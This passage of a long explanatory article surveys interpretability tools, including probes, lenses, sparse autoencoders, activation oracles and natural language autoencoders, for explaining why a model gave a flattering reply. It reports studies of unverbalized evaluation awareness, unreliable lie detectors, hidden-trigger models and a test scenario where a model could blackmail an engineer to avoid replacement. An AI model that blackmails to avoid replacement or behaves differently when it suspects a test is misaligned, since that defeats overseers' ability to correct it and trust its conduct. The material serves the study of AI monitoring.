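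*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) derived a direction for awareness of being tested from only 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair resembled "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The average difference in activations gave a direction that separated real prompts from test prompts in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The correlation between a prompt's score on this direction and the awareness shown in the model's output was below 0.19 in every model, and a random direction did better in four of the six. There was little to correlate with, since at least 94 percent of the outputs showed no awareness. Still, a direction that separates groups of prompts fairly well may not be very informative about a single response. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation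 Awareness* also found directions from contrasting prompts unreliable. Four of them had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, although one reached 0.931 on a single benchmark.

### When a probe has learned something else

A probe can learn any difference between its two sets of training examples, including one the investigator didn't intend. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, on exam questions from benchmarks and casual requests from users. It classified 98.8 percent of the exam questions as tests. But the probe had learned the format, so it also classified 94.5 percent of ordinary requests as tests once a language model had rewritten them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

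The remedy is to train the probe on matched examples, which differ in the property but not in whatever usually comes with it. When Devbunova retrained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, the error on reformatted requests fell to 7.2 percent. For the agreement probe, the investigator would need examples of users who want agreement and users who want criticism, each with good and bad plans, in both short and long conversations.

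Lie detectors have a similar weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as adding 7 and 6 and putting the answer in square brackets. They then supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below chance, because they rated the answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. At turn 61 of the business-plan conversation, the user has been hoping to hear "the plan is ready", so a probe of this kind might rate that reply as honest just because it complies with the user's wishes.

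Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the system prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly, to separate truth from obedience. They tested it on true and false answers inserted under the same system prompt, such as one telling the model to be a flat-earther. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B, while several earlier probes fell below 0.5. However, passing the known tests doesn't guarantee that a probe is reliable. On another model, Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed all three tests for misleading associations almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.171 on the answers given under a shared system prompt.

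A probe's good results in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to its results in another. Anthropic detected models with hidden triggers using a probe built from questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered yes and no, with a reported AUROC above 0.99. When von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe built the same way from a single question, it scored 0.549 on answers given in and out of character, and 0.325 when the system prompt was the same for both. Researchers should test a probe on settings they left out of training, preferably on the kind of conversation they want to explain.

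A truth probe that scores below chance may have learned to predict the model's answer instead of the truth, but the low score can be mistaken for evidence that the model is concealing information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained truth probes only on cases where the model answered as it should. In those cases the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe can learn either one. These probes scored near zero on deceptive cases. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases separated true from false perfectly, which showed that the activations still contained the information.

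#### Could the text alone have done it?

A text-only baseline tests whether the activations add anything beyond the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual version, which replaces the activations with word counts that give rare words more weight, then trains the same kind of classifier on the same labels. This baseline is hard to beat on some tasks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using only word patterns detected toxic text and jailbreak attempts with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98.

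On other tasks, the activations clearly help. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used requests with misleading wording to test probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. The probes were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for the stronger text classifiers. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared the two methods at finding unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. The probe found more in all six comparisons, by at least 21.6 percentage points.

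*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the more common label. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a stricter baseline, a probe on the average of the token embeddings before any layer has processed them. For turn 61, the text classifier should receive everything the model had read by then, including any reasoning the model wrote. If the classifier assigns as high a probability as the probe does to the user wanting agreement, the probe's reading adds little to the log.

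#### Labels with no meaning

Another check is to train a probe on random labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced these control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. If a probe is right 92 percent of the time on real labels and 85 percent on random ones, most of its success comes from its ability to fit arbitrary labels.

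The investigator can also randomize the labels while preserving a pattern that the probe might be relying on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the controls trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. In the business-plan case, the investigator could shuffle labels among replies at the same turn number to check that the probe detects more than a late turn. Longer conversations can also make a reliable probe fail.

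### Reading the score at turn 61

The investigator should choose the layer, token, threshold and method of combining scores before looking at turn 61, because if they try enough settings, one will probably give a high score. It also helps to compare the score with those of, say, 100 replies from similar conversations in which the user asked for criticism. If turn 61 scores higher than 99 of them and the probe passes the controls, the investigator has good evidence that the activation at that token contains information about the user's wish for agreement.

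A model can carry information that its output does not reflect, so finding information with a probe does not show that it produced the answer. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) rewrote test prompts until models did worse than chance at telling tests from ordinary use. Probes still separated the two with an AUROC above 0.98.

A high score for "the user wants agreement" would do little to show why the model gave its response. The user had defended the plan for sixty turns, so a capable model would probably register that the user wanted agreement whether it was flattering the user, staying consistent with its earlier praise or giving its honest judgement. A high score for "this statement is false" would be more informative, because it would be evidence against the explanation that the model judged the plan good.

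At most, the probe score could help explain why "ready" had a probability of 70 percent. It cannot explain why the user got that reply rather than "not yet", because every resampled reply starts from practically the same activation and so has the same score.

A probe detects only the property that its labels define. Someone has to suspect that the user's wish for agreement mattered, and collect examples of it, before they can use a probe to look for it at turn 61.

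## How are activations turned into words, and how far can the words be trusted?

An investigator with no suspicion about what happened at turn 61 needs a tool that doesn't require one. Several methods translate an activation into words, such as single vocabulary items, labels for learned components, answers to questions or whole paragraphs. The more detailed outputs can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but they contain more statements that could be false.

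### Single words

The logit lens is the simplest of these methods and needs no training. It takes the matrix that normally turns a model's final vector into token scores, applies it to an activation $h$ from an intermediate layer, and lists the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes it as

$$\mathrm{LL}_k(h) = \mathrm{top}_k\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

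where $W_U$ is the scoring matrix, "norm" is the model's usual final rescaling, and $k$ is commonly 30. The method treats the activation as if it had already passed through the remaining layers. But those layers may change how a concept is encoded, in which case the list can be meaningless even though the concept is present.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, accounts for the effect of the later layers. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If raising the fifth number of an activation by 0.01 raises the ninth number of a later vector by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. Researchers compute such tables at many token positions and average them. Multiplying an activation by the average table estimates how the later layers would typically transform it. Researchers can then score the result against the vocabulary.

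Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens gives every position equal weight, although some positions contribute mostly noise. Their J++ lens sorts activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines these tables with learned weights. In practice, the weights mainly discard clusters that produce poor word lists. The result is still one fixed table per layer, so it is as easy to use as the original. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens.

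In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested the original J-lens on 102 short passages about an unstated concept. One passage, whose concept is war, describes a ration book kept in a drawer and letters that stopped after a telegram. At the final full stop, the lens's top ten words included the concept for 10.8 percent of the passages, or 15.7 percent when the researchers pooled the words from eight layers. The lens did better on factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about Dallas, at 20.7 percent, or 41.3 percent with pooling. If "flattery" were missing from the lens's top words at turn 61, that would therefore be very weak evidence that the model was not flattering the user.

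Even a relevant word can be ambiguous. In a test scenario where emails describe a plan to wipe an AI assistant called Alex, the J-lens produced "survival" and "strategies" at a colon in the middle of a timestamp. The model may have been working out how Alex could survive, or it may just have understood what the emails were about.

### Labelled features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned components, called features. For each feature $k$, it computes a strength $f_k$ and then adds up the features' directions $d_k$ in proportion:

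$$f_k = \max(0,\; v_k \cdot h + b_k), \qquad h \approx c + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

Training adjusts the vectors $v_k$ and $d_k$ and the constants $b_k$ and $c$ so that the sum comes close to $h$, while a penalty or similar method keeps most of the strengths at zero. The SAE that De Schamphelaere and colleagues examined has about 131,000 features, but only a small number are active at any token.

The features come without names. To label one, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. In one test by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, a second model used such labels to predict which new passages would activate a feature, and it identified about 71 percent of those that did. An investigator who sees a feature labelled "reassuring someone" at turn 61 should therefore read some of the passages behind the label.

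SAEs also have gaps in their coverage, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes as unpredictable. A concept that was rare in the SAE's training text may have no feature of its own, even if the model represents it clearly. A list of features also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. For example, "disappointment", "founder" and "praise" could all be active because the model predicts that the founder will be disappointed without praise, or because the founder mentioned being disappointed by someone else's praise.

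### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so its output can say how such concepts relate. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. Early in the oracle's own computation, the software adds an activation $v$ from the original model to the vector $h$ at each placeholder:

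$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars mean a vector's length, so the added vector is always as long as the one it is added to. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

The training questions have known answers. Some are about a system prompt hidden from the oracle, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others are about which words came just before or after the activation. The set contains about a million examples, and training an oracle for the model Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one graphics chip.

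The researchers then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the model gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the model followed instructions hidden in a code, and the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59 percent to 52 percent. The oracles were not trained on activations from models with such secrets, so these results suggest that they learned something general about reading activations.

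Activation oracles are less reliable in practice. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and invented details when pressed to be specific. Many of their apparent successes could also be what the paper calls text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that text. Oracles can do this because much of their training consists of predicting nearby words. At turn 61, an oracle might recover "the plan is ready" and a flawed forecast, then infer flattery from them, as any reader of the log could.

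The wording of the question also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10 percent. A leading question can also prompt the oracle to make up a story that fits it. To limit the effect of option order, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asks again with the options swapped, and averages the results.

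Some of the poor results come from how researchers read the answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a sycophancy test, their answers were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, but the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the test's two groups with an AUROC of 0.83. The oracles also did better with more activations. When asked why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, one oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token alone and 2.10 from the last 50 tokens, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored when reading the full text.

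Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. In the secret-word game, one of their oracles was right 46.6 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.3 percent when they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, but only 19.4 percent of cases met that standard. Checking for agreement removes guesses that vary from one sample to the next, but it does not catch the errors of an oracle that always answers "No". A "no" is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, since an activation may contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots of this kind for particular concepts.

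### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Nobody has a list of everything an activation contains, so researchers cannot train a model to write full descriptions by showing it correct ones. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, avoids the problem by testing whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. It consists of two models, both starting as copies of the one under study:

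- The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description, usually four or five short paragraphs.
- The activation reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector. It keeps just the layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the rebuilt vector, training tries to minimise the average squared distance

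$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

over many activations and descriptions. The researchers first scale every activation to length one, so only its direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\big]}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$. If that error is 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

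Training from scratch fails because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, take the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The warm start usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. It also teaches the verbalizer to write about a model's thoughts by imitating guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 made from the text alone. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

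The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. In the open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description receives the reward $-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$ (omitting a logarithmic transformation used in practice). The update makes descriptions that scored higher than others in their group more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. At the same time, an ordinary training step moves the reconstructor's output closer to the original activations. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

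This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. Denamganaï describes a thought experiment in which the verbalizer consistently swaps the meanings of words, for example writing "hostile" for "friendly" and the reverse, and the reconstructor swaps them back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would be misled. To look for such private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

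NLAs need a lot of compute. A verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 100,000-token conversation could take 50 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider more than about 10,000 tokens impractical to cover. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This helped reveal that Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, because the signs were spread over the whole invented passage. But in the secret-word game, the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging diluted it.

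### English prompts and Russian replies

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to find out why. In one conversation, a distressed user mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The obvious explanation is that the model associated vodka with Russia.

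The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared. They suggested another cause, that the model took the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word was not necessary for the switch.

They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In every case, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply itself, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero. If the NLA simply tended to mention foreign languages, it would have mentioned the others too.

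The model settled on a language so early and with so little reason that the researchers suspected a fault in its training data. Someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the user's "real" language from faint clues and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

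The NLA's descriptions could have been wrong, but they led to predictions the researchers could check without the NLA, by editing the prompt and searching the data. An even more direct test would be to remove the faulty examples, train again and see whether the switching stops. The descriptions were also useful because they mentioned Russian when nobody had asked about it. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, the question itself might have prompted a yes.

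The same team used NLAs to investigate why the model reported its own answer to a sum when a rigged calculator returned a different one. They again checked the NLAs' descriptions with another method.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Researchers can also use NLAs to look for a suspicion that the model never writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one run, the model declined, and its reasoning did not mention a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

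To measure awareness of being tested across many conversations, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one and had the NLA describe the activations there. Another model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions showed this awareness. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers had no correct answer to compare with. Instead, they ran three tests in which the model's belief that it was being tested should become stronger or weaker, and checked whether the measurement changed in the same direction.

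They first compared tests with real use. Of 50 coding conversations from inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent for a popular set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. This comparison alone can't show that the original model was treating the task as a test, because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude and might itself recognise a well-known benchmark from the content of the activation.

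In the second test, the researchers added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. In all six evaluations they tried, the measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it, even where the model wrote nothing about being tested.

Finally, they made the prompts more realistic. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Across eleven evaluations, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

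The three results support the claim that the measurement tracks something like a suspicion of being tested, but its percentages are not probabilities that the model holds this belief. One reason is that a single description out of 50 is enough to flag a conversation. If each description had a 0.5 percent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, the method would flag 22 percent of conversations in which the model had no such suspicion, and 63 percent if it sampled 200 tokens instead of 50.

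The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the model stated this suspicion in writing more often than the NLA detected it. The random sample usually missed the short passage where the model said so, but even descriptions of the neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measurement to compare conditions. A rise from 5 to 20 percent between two versions of a prompt is informative, but 20 percent alone does not measure how much the model suspected a test.

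### True themes and false details

An NLA's descriptions can also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements. For the couplet about a rabbit and "grab it", one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. To see which statements deserve more trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 to ordinary texts and had another model check each claim in the descriptions against the original text.

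Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, a description correctly identified the subject but also named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The researchers also described the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim made at the final token was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier ones. At turn 61, "seeks reassurance about a business" in eight of ten descriptions would deserve much more weight than "the user's spouse objects" in one, although similar descriptions of neighbouring tokens are not independent evidence.

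The reconstructor can help a little in telling true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. A separate model could still use the same descriptions to answer multiple-choice questions about topic, sentiment or grammar with 79 to 86 percent accuracy.

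Claims counted as unsupported in these figures are not necessarily false. In the language-switching case, nothing in the prompt supported the claim that the user's first language was Russian, but the claim was valuable because it described something the model had inferred without good reason. Checking claims against the text can catch an invented quotation, but it cannot settle whether a statement about the model's own thinking is true.

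Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Lek's team suggests that a wrong detail can still help the reconstructor, perhaps because it indicates the right topic, as an invented Korean king would indicate Korean history. A different reward, based on the whole range of activations that could fit a description, slowed the increase in these problems.

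Bazzani and Mossing used a more direct method, in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became vague and full of hedges when this was done throughout training. Doing it only for a short phase at the end worked better and made checkable claims considerably more accurate.

### Reading the model or reading the text?

A description can be accurate and still add no information beyond what is in the log. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on questions about facts such as a country's currency. One method trains a model to answer questions about activations, much like an oracle. The other, called Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a prompt for a model with no special training. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reader was right 64 percent of the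 time and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same model also scored 64 percent when it read the original text instead of the activations.

The researchers then looked for cases where the answer could come only from the activations. They trained a model on biographies of invented people and asked the readers about those people. The trained reader named the right country 72 percent of the time when the details fitted what a name suggested, such as a likely country of origin, but only 3 percent of the time after the researchers shuffled the details among the people. With wholly invented names and details, both methods scored zero.

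In a reversed version of the test, the reader had the invented facts and the model under study did not. The reader still named the right favourite food in 45 percent of cases. At turn 61, a reader that shares the model's general knowledge could likewise explain the reply using its own knowledge of founders and investors.

Li and colleagues tested models of about 8 billion parameters and did not test NLAs. More broadly trained readers have since done better. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report that their oracles could recover biographical facts that a model had learned only in training and that were not in the text it was reading. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's author, the period of a piece of prose and the age group of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations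 than from the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not report when asked.

But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did even better from the text alone. When a small model gave the puzzling reply, an investigator may therefore learn more by asking a stronger model to read the log than by using an NLA. If the reply came from one of the strongest models, there may be no stronger model to ask.

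Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a separate objection to the test of success that NLAs use. They argue that a sentence can pick out the right activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can direct someone to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains sparkling water.

Denamganaï tested how much this matters. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two details. Another model had to pick the true account, using either the transcript or an NLA's description of one activation. Scores were scaled so that 0 percent meant no better than with the wrong description and 100 percent meant a perfect ranking. The transcript scored 92 to 100 percent, while the description scored 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B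 and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. An oracle's answer or a logit-lens list, used instead of the description, still scored lower than the transcript.

A wrong detail in that experiment is easy to correct from the log. But NLAs are meant for questions that can't be answered from the log, such as whether the user's wish for approval changed the model's reply.

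### Influence and outcome

Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, studied almost exactly this question. He asked two open models each survey question twice, once without pressure and once with it, such as a stated opinion or a claim that most people chose option C. If the answer changed towards the option the pressure favoured, he counted the model as swayed. He then used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the activation at the last token of the pressured prompt, and trained a simple classifier on the words of these descriptions.

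The descriptions were useful for predicting which way the pressure pointed (an AUROC of 0.81 in one test) and which answer the model was going to give (0.99). They were much less useful for predicting whether the pressure had changed the answer. Their best score for this on these surveys was 0.60, slightly below the 0.62 obtained from the answer alone. For turn 61, a description could therefore correctly mention both a founder who wants approval and an approving reply, without showing that the founder's wish for approval had led to the reply.

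The activations contained more information than the descriptions. For the claim that most people chose a certain option, a linear probe reached 0.86, while the descriptions reached 0.58. The probe's advantage was much smaller for a stated opinion. Sood suggests that the NLA's training never rewarded it for mentioning the connection. He added a sentence to some descriptions saying that the user's opinion had influenced the model, or that it had not. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one.

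Another possible reason is that finding out whether pressure changed an answer requires comparing two runs, and an activation comes from only one. The probe could have done well by detecting questions where the model was uncertain, because pressure is most likely to change those answers. Detecting that uncertainty would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the pressure had taken effect.

Sood tested only two small NLAs, and his classifier was based on word counts, so it could miss what a careful reader would notice. He also tried a language model as the reader, but it often overlooked a word that he had planted in every description of a swayed run. The descriptions did better when users stated opinions on a different set of 32 claims, predicting whether the model was swayed with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.92, although Sood thinks that repeated wording made this set easier.

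Other studies have found the same gap with hints in multiple-choice questions. In Denamganaï's experiments, a linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had changed the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and none of their attempts to improve the NLA helped. They think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. The successful probes are evidence against this as a general explanation, but the studies used different models and hints, so it could still be true of Qwen3-8B.

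*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on odd responses that models had given without any planted hint. For example, Gemma-3-27B read a short function called randomNum(max, min) and stated the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled the model. The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a quiz in which Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the response.

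Opus 4.8 did no better with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone. The tools' output often included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the odd response, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the response, the NLA's output stated a causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. Opus 4.8 could not run the edits itself during the quiz, because that would have given away the answers, but someone investigating a real conversation is free to run them.

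A tool that fails this quiz can still help the investigator choose which edit to try, as the descriptions mentioning Russian did. The choice of tokens to read also matters. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) traced how changes to a prompt affected a model's reasoning, and found that much of the influence passed through the tokens of the question and through filler words, rather than the meaningful words of the response. At turn 61, the colon or line break just before the reply may therefore be more useful to read than the word "ready".

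## How is it tested whether an internal state caused the response?

Suppose a description of the activation at the colon just before turn 61 mentions a founder who wants approval. To test whether that state helped produce the reply "the plan is ready", the investigator can replay the conversation, change the activation and see whether the reply becomes less likely. The investigator can alter a single vector, or even one direction within it, without changing the text, whereas editing the log changes everything the model computes from the edited words onwards.

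### Three ways to change an activation

These experiments need a measure of how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. The usual choice is the log-odds. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits of the tokens that begin the two answers, then at a temperature of 1

$$m = \log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = z_A - z_B, \qquad \Delta = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{edited}}$$

Suppose "ready" has a probability of 70 percent and "not ready" 30 percent, so the log-odds $m$ are 0.847. If an edit changes these probabilities to 40 and 60 percent, $m$ falls to −0.405 and the effect $\Delta$ is about 1.25. For longer answers, the investigator adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. Log-odds also make some effects easier to see than percentages do. For example, an edit that lowers an answer's probability from 99.9 to 99 percent lowers its log-odds by 2.3.

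Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another:

1. Write a second version of the log that differs in one respect and has the same number of tokens. At turn 48, for example, "I quit my job" could become "Sam quit his job", where Sam is a business partner.
2. Run the model on both versions and save the activations.
3. Run the original again, but at one token and one layer, put in the activation from the second version.
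4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and measure the log-odds again.

If the log-odds are 0.847 in the original and −0.405 in the second version, and the patch brings them to about 0.22, that one activation accounts for roughly half of the difference.

A patch brings in everything the model computed at that token in the other run. Removing a direction is more selective. If $d$ is a vector of length one pointing along "the user wants approval", the edited activation is

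$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

which leaves nothing along $d$ and everything else as it was. A gentler version sets the amount along $d$ to its average over many texts instead of zero.

Steering adds the direction $d$ to the activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert d$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition relative to the length of $h$. Steering shows what effects a state can have, which is weaker evidence about why the model gave a past reply. Steering strongly enough towards "the user wants approval" might produce praise even in a conversation where the model had praised the plan for some other reason. Removal better addresses the question about turn 61 because it tests whether the reply depended on the state.

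### "Texas" in two places

Where an edit is made matters as much as what it changes. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) returned to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time with Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. The J-lens showed "Texas" at the "Dallas" token from layer 6 and at the last token before the answer from layer 23.

They then swapped one state for another:

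$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,\lvert h \cdot d_o \rvert\, d_n$$

Here $d_o$ is the direction for the old word, "Texas", and $d_n$ is the direction for the new one, "California". The edit removes the activation's "Texas" component and adds a "California" component $s$ times as large. Swaps like this at the city token led the model to name the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 pairs of US cities. A similar test with countries succeeded in 98 percent of pairs, and random edits never worked.

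At the last token, the same swap redirected at most 8 percent of the US answers and 22 percent of the others. For Dallas, it made the model say "California" instead of the capital, "Sacramento". The model apparently works out the capital from the "Texas" at the city token and makes little use of the "Texas" at the last token, although a lens shows the word at both tokens.

Zahedi and colleagues also copied whole activations from a run about Oakland into the run about Dallas. Copying at the city token changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying at the last token changed it only from layer 25 on. This is because by layer 25 the model has already moved the relevant information from the city token to later tokens. Similarly, an investigator who edits activations only at the colon before turn 61 could find no effect because the model had already used the state at turn 48, or in an earlier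 layer.

A failed swap can also mean that the direction was wrong. On prompts that asked for a word's opposite, swaps along J-lens directions worked for only one of 100 pairs of words, but copying the word's whole activation worked 80 percent of the time. So the model was using the word, but the lens had no good direction for it. The failure at the last token in the Dallas question is more informative, because the same kind of direction worked at the city token.

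A feature may have no effect on a response even if it has the right label and is active in the right place. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to be about green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did nothing. When they traced which later features each one fed into, they found that the second fed mostly into features for writing colours as numeric codes, so they predicted that it would matter for a question about the code for green. Suppressing it there changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

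### Tracing an answer back through the model

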